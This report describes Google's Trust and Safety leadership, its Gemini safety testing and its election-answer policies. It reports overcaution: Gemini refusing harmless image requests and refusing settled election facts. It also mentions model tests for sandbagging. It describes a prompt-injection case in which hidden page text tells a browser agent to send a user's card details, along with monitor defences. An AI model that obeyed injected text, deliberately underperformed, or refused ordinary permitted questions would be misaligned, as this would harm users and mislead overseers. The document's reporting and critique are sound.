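# Google's Trust and Safety leaders and their public record on generative AI

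## Who led Trust and Safety, and what Google said it was for

Google's Trust and Safety organisation writes and enforces the rules on how people may use the company's products. Most large internet companies have a similar department, and the field is also called trust and safety. Google's covers products including Gmail, Maps, Search and advertising, and in recent years it has also tested what the company's AI systems produce. The most important executives in its history are Tom Siegel, Kristie Canegallo and Laurie Richardson.

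To enforce a rule across billions of items, staff first need a rule that different reviewers will apply in the same way. They then have to find the material that breaks it, through software, user complaints or tips from outside bodies, and decide whether it stays up. The software is usually a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories such as allowed and not allowed. Classifiers miss some forbidden material and wrongly flag some allowed material, and adjusting one to catch more forbidden material usually increases the number of wrong flags.

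Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request, complicated this work. A conventional search engine links to pages that other people wrote. Gemini, the name Google uses for both a family of AI models and its chatbot, was called Bard as a chatbot until February 2024. The chatbot generates its own answers, so a harmful answer is Google's output. Nobody can review these answers in advance because each is generated only when a user asks. Developers therefore rely in part on red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it produce harmful or forbidden results.

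### The three leaders

Siegel worked at Google from 2004 to 2019. Kenrick Cai's Reuters report, published in Claims Journal as *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More Than Social Media* (2026), describes him as the founder of the trust and safety team and a former vice president. Siegel left after concluding that the industry was "plateauing" in its ability to create safe online spaces. He then co-founded TrustLab, a start-up whose tools help companies detect safety threats. In September 2026 he became the first executive director of the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research body at the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, and used the occasion to criticise AI companies, including Google.

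Canegallo came from government. According to HSToday's *DHS Chief of Staff Kristie Canegallo to be Acting Deputy Secretary*, she worked in the Bush and Obama administrations from 2005 to 2017, the last three years as White House deputy chief of staff for implementation. United States of Care, a health-care group, lists her as a board member on its *Kristie Canegallo* page, and her biography there includes the Affordable Care Act among the programmes she helped carry out.

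Canegallo's time at Google overlapped with Siegel's by about a year. In *Meet the teams keeping our corner of the internet safer*, she wrote on 5 February 2019 that she had joined Google "a year ago to lead its Trust and Safety organisation" (Canegallo, 2019), which puts her in charge from early 2018. Siegel stayed with the company until 2019. The two accounts are compatible, since he may have worked under or beside her for his last year or moved to other duties, but Reuters does not report which. Her statement is the firmer guide to who was in charge because she made it on Google's own blog while she held the job.

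Canegallo left in 2021, before Bard or Gemini existed; Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. Her statements as head of Trust and Safety, including a 2020 post on elections, therefore cannot be read as positions on either product. She did lead the organisation that Google later put to work on generative AI. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, dates her start as chief of staff at the US Department of Homeland Security to January 2022 and her promotion to acting deputy secretary to 21 July 2023. Accounts of her years there describe her managing large budgets and workforces, and no known source connects her with AI work at the department.

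Richardson had also been chief of staff at the US Treasury in the Obama administration. Before leading Trust and Safety, she was Google's vice president for strategic response and a senior adviser to its chief executive, according to her biography from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES). Neither that biography nor Google's profile of her gives the date she took over Trust and Safety or shows whether anyone held the post between her and Canegallo. If the handover was direct, it happened in 2021 or soon after.

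In February 2026 she signed the foreword to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company's annual public account of how it governs and tests its AI, as vice president for Trust and Safety. This is the latest dated evidence that she held the job. No report of her departure has appeared since, so she was probably still in the post in December 2026.

Amanda Storey, managing director of Trust and Safety for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, has also represented the organisation in public. In February 2025 she gave evidence at the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's session on misinformation and harmful algorithms (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

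### The remit in Google's words

Canegallo's 2019 post is the most detailed of the company's short descriptions of what the organisation was for. She published it the week she spoke at a conference on content moderation at the European Parliament, and its examples reflect that audience. She referred to "thousands of people" working to protect users, and listed product specialists, engineers, lawyers, data scientists and former law-enforcement officials among the team. The abuse they dealt with ranged from email scams to images of child sexual abuse.

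According to the post, Google aimed for "both accuracy and scale" and divided the work between people and software. It had once relied heavily on users to report violent extremism, but by 2019 its software was the first to identify most of the terrorist content it removed. Specialists in the relevant language and subject then reviewed what the software had flagged. Charities, other technology companies and government referral units, such as Europol's, could also alert Google to suspect content.

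The same method did not work for hate speech. Definitions and slang differ between countries, which makes it hard for a classifier to separate abuse from ordinary speech. Canegallo conceded that automatic detection would take time to improve. Google had meanwhile set up a dedicated team of language specialists in the European Union, and she credited the team with making review faster and more accurate.

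To show the size of the effort, she gave figures for several products:

| Product | Period | What Google reported |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 2017 | 3.2 billion ads removed for breaking its policies; 79 million blocked for luring users to sites with malware |
| YouTube | July to September 2018 | More than 7 million videos removed; 224 million comments blocked |
| Drive, Photos, Blogger and others | The year before the post | More than 38,000 pieces of hate speech and 160,000 of violent extremism removed |

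These figures measure scale and are of little use for judging accuracy. They count what Google took down, with no estimate of what it missed or removed by mistake. If one in a thousand of the advertising removals had been wrong, Google would have wrongly removed 3.2 million ads in a year. The rows cover different periods, so they cannot be added into a total. The fourfold gap between extremism and hate speech in the last row does not measure how common each was. By Canegallo's own account, Google's machines were much better at finding extremism, which may explain some of the gap.

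Two later descriptions come from undated biographies of Richardson, neither of which mentions AI. The IFES biography, apparently the earlier one, says she leads the team that "develops and enforces product policies" to protect users, prevent abuse and make sure that Google is "a trusted source of information". Google's *Laurie Richardson* profile says her team protects users and platforms from abuse "by developing the policies and technology" that keep products safe and reliable. This version adds technology and leaves out enforcement and trusted information.

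The new wording may reflect its audience, since IFES supports elections around the world and a biography for its readers has an obvious reason to emphasize trusted information. It is weak evidence that Google had stopped judging the quality of information or shifted the team from enforcing rules to engineering. The 2019 post already described engineers on the team and machines doing most of the first detection of terrorist content. Enforcement also continued. The *Progress Report* that Richardson signed describes automated systems and human reviewers looking for misuse of Google's consumer products after launch.

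The word "technology" also does not specify which teams build which tools. According to the U.S. Congress witness biography *Royal Hansen, VP of Engineering, Google* (December 2025), Hansen had until recently led a separate Privacy, Safety and Security team. That team was the central engineering group for the technology that keeps users safe online, and its work included countering abuse. Richardson's profile therefore does not establish that her organisation builds most of the tools that enforce its rules.

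Staff numbers are another gap. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes rolling layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft and other platforms, and political pressure on them to stop removing misinformation about Covid and vaccines. Canegallo's figure of "thousands of people" predates those cuts and may include people outside her own organisation, so it is not a reliable guide to staffing in the Gemini years.

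### The division of labour with Google DeepMind

Trust and Safety was one of several groups at Google working on responsible AI. Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds the Gemini models, had its own responsibility team under Helen King, and there were other teams elsewhere in the company. In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a reorganisation in *Building for our AI future*, a note to employees that the company published. The responsible-AI teams in Google Research moved to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams, which he did not name, had recently moved into Trust and Safety, where Google was putting more money into testing and evaluating AI.

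Pichai said the aim was clearer responsibility at every stage, and the arrangement follows a technical distinction between models and products. A model is the trained system, and a product, such as the Gemini app, adds controls to it in the form of standing instructions, filters that block or redirect answers, and searches that check answers against current information. Some dangers come mainly from the model, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Others depend on the product and its users, so the same model may need tighter limits in an app that teenagers use.

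Google also separates models from applications in its approval process. Google says a Launch Review forum at DeepMind approves the release of models, while applications go through a separate system of expert risk reviews and forums for particular kinds of product. An AGI Futures Council sits above both and offers views and recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities. It is made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad human-level abilities.

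Trust and Safety's place in this scheme is clearer at working level than at the top. A job advertisement from May 2026, Google's *Associate Principal* (2026), sought someone for its generative AI group to "direct the safety roadmap for high-priority GenAI launches" and to take responsibility for testing frameworks and measures to reduce harm. Staff with such duties plainly shape what goes into a product. It is unclear whether they can stop one, because the published outline of the application reviews does not identify the organisation that runs the reviews or the person who makes the final decision.

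Richardson signed the foreword to a report that also covers the Frontier Safety Framework, which contains DeepMind's protocols for severe risks from its most capable models. She was speaking there for the whole company, as in her other public statements on Gemini, so the foreword is not evidence that she had authority over DeepMind's decisions.

### The reorganisation of 2026

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced changes at Google DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis was stepping down as its chief executive to become chairman, and the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several colleagues to start a company in which Google would invest.

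Later that month, Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news of a second change, after the newspaper saw an internal email. The e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks credits her with the story in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Google was moving about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put the date in early September.

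The group did some of the most sensitive testing in the company, examining models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots on users. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, by the free-expression campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, is the fullest retelling of the *Journal*'s account. Team members feared that their research would be less independent and that they would be less able to detect threats. They expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, and so to know less about which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that would remain in DeepMind, and Google refused.

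Google denied that its safety work would suffer. "Many teams across Google work on AI safety and responsibility," the company told the *Journal*, adding that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their ability to inform the safety of models and products. The statement, as Blueprint for Free Speech quotes it, does not address access to the Gemini developers or the refused transfers. The staff were predicting harm rather than reporting it, but their worry deserves weight because it rests on the company's own earlier reasoning. In 2024 Pichai had moved responsible-AI teams into DeepMind to put them near the people building the models. Two years later Google was moving a responsibility team the other way, and the published part of its reply does not explain why closeness now mattered less.

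The accounts of the move do not report any change to Trust and Safety, but an indirect effect is quite possible because the two groups may now share a division. In 2017 Kent Walker was a senior vice president whose job title included Trust and Safety, according to Stanford Law School's *Kent Walker* (2017) biography. He is now president of global affairs. GASA's *Kent Walker* page, a speaker's biography from an anti-scam organisation, says he oversees the teams for content policy, government affairs, legal matters and risk, and chairs Google's AI Responsibility Council. If Trust and Safety still reports to him, the former DeepMind staff have joined the division that already included Richardson's organisation, and Google's phrase about bringing teams closer together would be fairly literal. However, a job title from 2017 is weak evidence for a reporting line in 2026, and Walker's current biography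 mentions content policy but does not name Trust and Safety.

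## How Google's rules and tests for Gemini work

Google has publicly described much the same safety measures for Gemini since October 2023, when the chatbot was still called Bard. *Our responsible approach to building guardrails for generative AI*, a Google post from that month, listed rules on forbidden content, classifiers to enforce them, red teaming by staff and outsiders, and continual retuning of the company's models. Three reports with forewords by Laurie Richardson have since added detail.

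The first, Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (May 2024), divides the work into a lifecycle of four phases, which are Research (studying risks), Design (policies and technical protections), Govern (testing and monitoring) and Share (what Google publishes about its models). Richardson presented the same lifecycle in a keynote at Google's Responsible AI Summit in Paris later that year. She described her own organisation's direct role in it, saying that Trust and Safety teams were "pioneering testing, training and red-teaming techniques" for generative AI products.

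Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) replaced the four phases with "govern, map, measure, manage", the headings of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The February 2026 report changed the headings again, to seven layers of governance, and devoted much more space to AI agents. In *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, the post announcing it, Richardson and King (2026) called the approach "now fully embedded" in product development and research. The changing headings make it hard to follow any one part of the work from year to year. The only testing figure in both the 2025 and 2026 reports is a count of red-team exercises.

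### From the rules to the launch

Google has two sets of rules for its AI products. The Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy sets out what users may not do with the products. Content safety policies apply to the models and products, and cover harmful output in areas such as child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information. A user who asks Gemini to write a phishing email is misusing the product, whereas dangerous medical advice in reply to an innocent question is a failure of the product. Google credits the rules to "internal and external experts" without naming a team. Trust and Safety probably had a large part in them, since developing product policies is the core of its job.

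According to the 2025 report, a risk assessment before launch identifies the applications whose risks are serious or new enough to need special testing. Google then runs evaluations, which score a system's answers to prepared prompts, mostly to check for known risks, and red teaming, which is a freer search for problems that nobody has listed. Google increasingly uses AI for both, including "autoraters", models that score other models' answers. Autoraters allow far more testing than human reviewers could manage, but one with the same blind spot as the model under test will pass that model's bad answers.

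Some tests apply to the model and others to the finished product. Before releasing Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google tested the model for offensive hacking ability, persuasion, harm to children and self-proliferation (the ability to spread copies of itself). Tests of a finished product check whether it follows the policies written for it.

Developers can respond to a bad result by changing the model. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that score better. The reports do not name the team that does this for Gemini, although Google DeepMind builds the models. Developers can also add protections outside the model, such as filters and standing instructions. The 2025 report credits Trust and Safety for its part in this work. Google says it uses the team's experience of fighting abuse to set protections for both models and applications.

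Next, in a launch review, executives with expertise in responsible AI look at the test results, protections and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch. Some requirements are fixed in advance. For example, an application that generates audio or video must include a reliable way to mark its output, such as Google's SynthID watermark. Google then releases many products in stages, first to staff, then to outside testers, then to a small share of users. It also staggers releases by country and language, and requires extra testing before it opens a product to under-18s.

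After launch, Google collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, examines usage logs and watches social media for complaints. It repeats earlier tests to see whether a product still follows the rules, and checks whether a fault in one product also exists in others. The reports do not identify which team does this work or searches for misuse, but Trust and Safety has traditionally handled enforcement against abusive users.

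### A request about a dangerous act

According to the 2023 post, if Google's classifiers detect a prompt or an answer that breaks the rules, the product gives no response, and on subjects such as dangerous acts or self-harm it may direct the user to sources of help. The later reports explain in more detail how the system handles such a request.

Google describes protections for Gemini when a person enters a prompt and when the model produces its output. Suppose a user asks how to carry out a stunt that could easily kill him. A classifier checks the prompt before the model answers. If it flags the request, the user gets no instructions but may be referred to a source of help. If he disguises the request as a scene for a novel, the classifier may let it through. The model's training and standing instructions should then lead it to decline or to write the scene without usable detail. If the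 model gives usable instructions anyway, a second check on the output can still block them.

How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same requests as the first. If each check missed one dangerous request in ten, and the misses were unrelated, one in a hundred would pass both. But a disguise that gets a request past the first check may well help it past the second, so the true figure would be higher. Google's reports do not give a miss rate for either check, or the rate at which the filters block harmless questions, such as a worried parent asking why the stunt is dangerous.

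### The Content Adversarial Red Team

The Content Adversarial Red Team (CART), part of Trust and Safety, looks for disguises like the novelist's. In a job advertisement from around May 2024, Google called it "a new team" in a unit named Trust and Safety Intelligence. Its testers pose as a particular kind of user and try unscripted prompts to find "unknown unknowns". Google's *Manager, Content Adversarial Red Team* (2026), an advertisement posted in May of that year, shows the team still in Trust and Safety. The team looks for harmful content, harmful behaviour by agents and "neutrality issues", while other red teams deal with privacy and security.

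CART completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, according to the 2026 report. The 2025 report gave a figure of more than 150 but did not specify the period. CART was still new in May 2024, so the earlier figure may cover all of its exercises up to the start of 2025, or only some of them. The two figures therefore do not establish that testing more than doubled in a year.

The two figures also don't show how many faults CART found. Google does not define an exercise, which could be one tester's afternoon or several weeks of work by a group. An exercise that finds nothing counts the same as one that finds a serious flaw, whether or not the product team fixes the flaw. The reports don't give the number of serious faults found, the share fixed before launch or the number of launches Google delayed because of them, all of which would be more informative. The 2026 advertisement shows that Google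 expects product teams to use the results, because the manager must make sure they are "actionable and valuable for product teams". It also describes CART as supporting the company's "more critical, high-profile" launches, so many smaller ones probably go ahead without it.

### Testing agents

An agent is an AI system that acts for the user, for example by filling in forms or buying things online. Testers therefore have to check an agent's actions as well as its text, because an action may be harmful even if the text breaks no rules. Agents also read web pages that strangers control. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a page or document, hoping the agent will follow them.

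If a user asks the Gemini agent in Google's Chrome browser to buy a train ticket, a page the agent visits could contain hidden text telling it to send the user's card details to another site. According to the 2026 report, a classifier checks each page for such instructions. If the classifier misses them, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic reviews the agent's proposed action and can veto it if it does not fit the user's request. Other controls restrict the agent to data related to the task, and the user must confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords.

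Testing these defences on the live internet would be risky, legally awkward and hard to do at scale. Google therefore built a sandbox, an enclosed imitation of online services where testers can expose an agent to current attacks over many steps without endangering real sites or users. In February 2026, the company was also "currently implementing" "Buddy Agents", which log what the tested agent does and judge in real time whether it is following the rules. Google was also developing a way to test agents over long exchanges that involve personal data.

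Trust and Safety's Novel AI Testing team leads the large-scale evaluation of such systems. It also tests Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on data from other services if the user agrees. Google's job advertisement *Head of Novel AI Testing, Trust and Safety*, online by January 2025, says that unlike CART, which improvises, the team develops structured tests of safety, neutrality and fairness for products that have no standard method of testing.

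The sandbox is a sensible precaution, but it can only test the attacks its builders put in it. A Buddy Agent is also an AI system, so it may miss the same trick that fooled the agent it monitors. Google says that Gemini 3, released in late 2025, was better at resisting prompt injection, but the progress report doesn't give the attack success rate before or after the improvement.

### The image failure of February 2024

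The best public test of Google's process came before most of these reports, at the start of February 2024, when Google gave Gemini the ability to create images of people. Albergotti (2024) reported in the Semafor article *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* that Gemini had put women and people of colour into pictures of Vikings, Nazis and the Pope. It also often refused requests for images of white people. Michigan Public (2024) reported that conservative commentators accused Google of anti-white bias. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after the launch.

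Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that the company had tuned Gemini's image generator to avoid known faults of such tools and to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned, but warned that Gemini would sometimes produce offensive or inaccurate results again.

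If that explanation is right, the failure began in the protections themselves. Albergotti also thought the cause was faulty tuning rather than a plan to distort history. A filter for violent or sexual material would not have stopped an inoffensive but historically inaccurate picture of a Viking. Testers needed to ask for historical figures and for people of a stated race, then check the results for accuracy and needless refusals. Such requests were ordinary, and users found the problem quickly.

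Launch review also missed the problem. SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the feature had gone through several internal reviews. Google had reportedly not tested every way the feature might produce unexpected results. No company could test them all, but the report suggests that the weakness was in the material the reviewers had, and that another review would not have helped much.

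Pichai told staff on 27 February that the responses were "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, better launch processes, and "robust evals and red-teaming". Within three months Google had moved responsibility teams into Trust and Safety and was recruiting for CART, whose later brief includes the neutrality problems the image tool had shown. This sequence fits his promise, but Google has not published when it decided to create CART, and it may have planned the team before the failure.

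Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety While Others Work* (2024) reported on 1 March that Google was cutting fewer than 10 jobs from a trust and safety group of about 250. At the same time, a manager was asking for volunteers to stand by over the weekend for "rapid adversarial testing on high priority topics". The details came from unnamed insiders. One said the cuts would not affect people working directly on Gemini, and another described an overwhelming workload across the wider organisation.

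Google told Bloomberg that it had planned the cuts long before, and that the reorganisation would give its AI products more support and eventually allow it to add trust and safety jobs. The cuts removed under 4 per cent of one group, too few to explain the image failure, which came before them. The weekend rota is more revealing, because Google arranged these urgent tests by volunteers after the product had already failed publicly.

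Hassabis had suggested that images of people might return within a few weeks, but they took about six months. In August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced their return with a newer model, Imagen 3, first for paying users and in English. The company said it had improved its evaluation sets and red-teaming exercises. It also ruled out realistic images of identifiable people, any depiction of minors, and excessively violent or sexual scenes. The release followed the staged approach that Google's reports recommend.

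### Late and thin safety documents

Outsiders can judge most of this process only by what Google publishes. The basic document is the model card, which summarizes a model's purpose, how developers tested it and its limits. Google researchers helped introduce model cards in 2019, and Google said in its February 2025 progress report that it published them for its most capable models.

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a public report on the model's abilities and risks. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024, where it and other companies had agreed to publish such information.

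Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the card "meager" and part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He noted that it lacked key results, such as whether red teams could get the model to give instructions for biological weapons. He thought this suggested that Google had released the model before it finished testing, but said Google might have finished and was now withholding results until a model reached all its users.

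Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It described the release as a "preview" and said a fuller technical report would follow with the final version. This is partly reasonable, because staged release is one of Google's own safety measures and a model may change before the final version. But people could already use the preview, exposing them to any risks it carried before outside experts could check how Google had tested it. Bankston's first explanation remains a suspicion, because Google could have tested the model on time and published the results late.

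A longer report followed in late June, but the dispute continued. In August the campaign group PauseAI published a letter signed by 60 British lawmakers that accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". The lawmakers objected to the delay, to the lack of detail about outside testing and to Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and give the dates of their work.

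DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and confirmed that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. The statement Nolan quotes does not name the other testers or give any dates. Other companies drew similar criticism. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

Google's later documents are better. The 2026 progress report records that a safety report accompanied the launch of Gemini 3, and it names the UK institute and three other outside evaluators, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) runs to more than 30 pages. It has sections on safeguards that operate while the model is answering, on monitoring and action against accounts after launch, and on independent testing. It also covers whether the model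 recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. This largely answers the complaint that the documents were thin. To answer the complaint about timing, Google will need to publish such reports by the day the public first gets access, even when it calls the release a preview.

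## Elections: from disinformation campaigns to chatbot answers

Google's election work in 2020 dealt mainly with attacks and deception by outsiders. It set out its plans for that year's presidential race in *Supporting the 2020 U.S. election*, a post that Canegallo (2020) signed on 3 February, the day of the Iowa caucuses. The company promised that Trust and Safety teams would work around the clock to "monitor and disrupt" account hijackings, disinformation campaigns and "inauthentic activity". The post does not define "inauthentic activity", which usually means networks of accounts that hide who runs them. Rules against voter suppression and misrepresentation applied to advertising, YouTube and the Google Play app store.

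Most of the tools in the post were for security. The Advanced Protection Program adds protection to the accounts of likely hacking targets, such as candidates and journalists. Project Shield, from Google's Jigsaw unit, keeps election websites running when attackers flood them with traffic. Google also exchanged leads with the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and extended its public archive of political ads to cover state-level candidates. The only mention of AI was of research with Jigsaw on detecting deepfakes.

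The post included a figure for phishing emails (Gmail blocked more than 100 million a day) but none for disinformation campaigns. That December, Amanda Storey, then a director in Trust and Safety, gave one of the few election-specific numbers. She wrote in *Our work on the 2020 U.S. election* (Storey, 2020) that Google had temporarily paused more than 5 million ads after the polls closed.

Because Canegallo had spent years in the Obama White House, conservatives could accuse this work of partisanship. Her career is weak evidence for that charge, since she had also worked in the Bush administration, and the post offers its tools to campaigns without distinguishing between parties. But the post can't disprove the charge. That would require a record of the ads, videos and accounts Google acted against, sorted by political side, and some measure of how often each side broke the rules. Google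 has instead offered assurances, such as its August 2024 statement that it enforced its policies "regardless of political affiliation or content".

### Synthetic media in campaign advertising

Generative AI made it cheap for a campaign to produce convincing footage of an opponent saying something he never said. It also created the risk that Google's own chatbot would answer voters' questions wrongly.

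By December 2023, Google required election advertisers to disclose prominently when their ads contained realistic material that had been digitally altered or generated, with AI or other tools. Google's *How we’re approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* (2023) described the company as the first in the industry to require this. Anyone running federal or state election ads in the US must also verify their identity and show in the ad who paid for it.

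As Google worded it in 2024, the rule covers synthetic content that "does not authentically depict real or realistic-looking people or events". It would therefore require a label on a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, but not on an obvious cartoon of the same scene. A video of a real person reading an AI-written script would probably not need a label either, because the footage would be authentic.

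Enforcement begins with the advertiser's own declaration. On some YouTube formats, the advertiser ticks a box and Google adds the label. This is a weak safeguard because an advertiser who wants to deceive voters has the least reason to tick the box. Google's standing elections page, *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*, describes automatic detection of undisclosed AI material in YouTube creators' videos but describes no equivalent for ads. Identity checks and the public ad archive should deter some cheating, because opponents and journalists can see an ad and who paid for it. Google's election posts of 2023, 2024 and 2026 do not give the number of ads it rejected for lacking a disclosure.

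### The block on election answers

To address the second problem, Google said in its December 2023 announcement that from early 2024 it would restrict which election questions Bard and its experimental AI search would answer, "out of an abundance of caution". The announcement concerned the US elections, but The Decoder reported that Google said Gemini avoided election results worldwide. The Decoder also found that the chatbot would not confirm Joe Biden's victory in 2020.

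In August 2024 Google extended the restrictions to AI Overviews (the summaries above ordinary search results), AI summaries of YouTube live chats, image generation in Gemini, and Gems (customised versions of the chatbot). BetaNews' *Donald Trump vs. Kamala Harris* (2024) named Laurie Richardson as the executive who presented the update. Google's reason was that the technology "can make mistakes as it learns or as news breaks".

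On polling day in November 2024, Gemini answered a user's question about the election with "I can’t help with responses on elections and political figures right now", Fortune (2024) reported. It added that it sometimes made mistakes and suggested Google Search.

AI Forensics, an independent group that audits algorithms, found that the block worked well in the Gemini chatbot. Its July report, *Chatbots* (2024), put Gemini's consistency in moderating election questions at 98 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for Microsoft's Copilot. The web version of ChatGPT had no additional election block. But AI Forensics also found that Google had not applied the block to Gemini's API, which software developers use to send questions directly to the model.

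That gap gave researchers a rough idea of what Gemini might have told voters without the block. In the summer of 2024, the research group AlgorithmWatch put 817 prompts about three German state elections to four AI models and collected almost 600,000 answers. AlgorithmWatch reported in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* that 45 per cent of answers from Gemini's API were inaccurate before the first two elections and 60 per cent before the third, compared with about 14 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It cautioned that API answers can differ from chatbot answers, and found that Gemini's browser version blocked election questions so effectively that ordinary users should not have seen these errors.

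Earlier in 2024, a report from the AI Democracy Projects (2024) on an American test had similar findings, with Gemini getting nearly two-thirds of its answers wrong, according to Fortune (2024).

Given these error rates, Google was right to block questions about how and where to vote. A wrong deadline can keep someone from voting, while a refusal with a link to Google Search delays them by a few seconds. Copilot's partial blocking was riskier. *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation*, Democracy Reporting International's test of chatbots on the 2024 European elections, found that 11 of Copilot's 30 specific answers were partly or completely wrong.

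The case for blocking answers about settled facts is much weaker. The winner of the 2020 election was not going to change as news broke, and refusing to name him could suggest that the result was in doubt.

The block also outlasted the 2024 election. On 20 January 2025, Gemini refused to give the day, time or place of Donald Trump's inauguration, while ChatGPT and Grok provided them. NewsBusters' *Google AI Undermines Trump's Inauguration in Latest Act of Defiance* (2025), from the conservative Media Research Center, presented the refusal as political. The comparison shows that Google was more restrictive than its rivals, at a time when voters needed little protection. It is poor evidence of bias against Trump, because the same policy had stopped Gemini from confirming that Biden beat him.

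### From refusals to official data

Google had loosened the restrictions in its search summaries by September 2025. That month, the election-policy group States United collected 216 Google AI answers to basic questions about registering and election dates, and found factual errors in 6.9 per cent. In a second round in January and February 2026, with more kinds of question but fewer states, it found none. Some of that improvement occurred because Google began to replace many election summaries with lists of links from about 2 February, and these lists contain no claims to check.

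States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) also shows why accuracy alone is a limited measure. Before the change, 44 per cent of Google's summaries about candidates for governor left out declared candidates. About 56 per cent of all its summaries mentioned the state's official election website. After the change none did, although users got more links. When the researchers asked Google's AI the reason for the change, its answer included accuracy and making AI search more profitable. This is not good evidence of Google's motives, since a chatbot is not a reliable source on its maker's business decisions.

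The Gemini app had begun answering election questions by June 2026. Bernard (2026) ran a quick test for *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* and got answers from both Gemini and AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google Search. Ordinary search results still did not include AI-generated text on elections.

In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, posted on 9 September, Richardson (2026) announced election tools for AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app. The tools would provide polling places and registration deadlines from state and local governments and Democracy Works, a non-profit that collects such data from election officials. Live results would come from the Associated Press. The post does not mention the old block, but Google's policy had clearly changed from keeping its AI away from elections to supplying it with official information.

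Democracy Works said in *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), published the same day, that its information would be available in Search, including AI Mode and AI Overviews, and would reach the Gemini app "soon".

Much of the rest of Richardson's post covered work Google was already doing in 2020, including Project Shield, the Advanced Protection Program and its efforts against influence operations. The newer material concerned AI. Google promised further limits on misleading election images but did not describe those limits. It also offered election officials and campaigns access to an AI model that finds and fixes software flaws.

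### How accurate the answers were in 2026

The most detailed results for a Gemini model come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. In June 2026 its researchers asked six models questions about ten states in English and Spanish, collecting 400 answers from each. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) rated 84 per cent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's English answers to ordinary voter questions accurate, specific and complete. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better, at 89 per cent. Gemini was the only model that did not give an outdated deadline for correcting a mismatched ballot signature in Arizona.

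Gemini's score was more than 20 points lower in Spanish. In 18 per cent of its replies to leading questions about election controversies, it neither rejected nor endorsed the claim. The researchers asked each question only once, and they used an API with web search switched on, so the Gemini app may have behaved differently. They also ran the test before Google's September announcement. Even so, a score of 84 per cent is much better than the 2024 results, and it makes a blanket refusal much harder to defend.

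Other studies give a less favourable picture of chatbots as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that nearly 36 per cent of election answers from Gemini and three rivals contained a factual error. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reported in October that 13.9 per cent of answers on voting logistics from seven AI services, three of them Google's, were outdated or inaccurate. The services gave no usable answer to 14 per cent of voting questions in English and 32 per cent in Spanish. These figures combine results from several services, and Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors in Gardner's study, so neither study's overall error rate can be taken as Gemini's.

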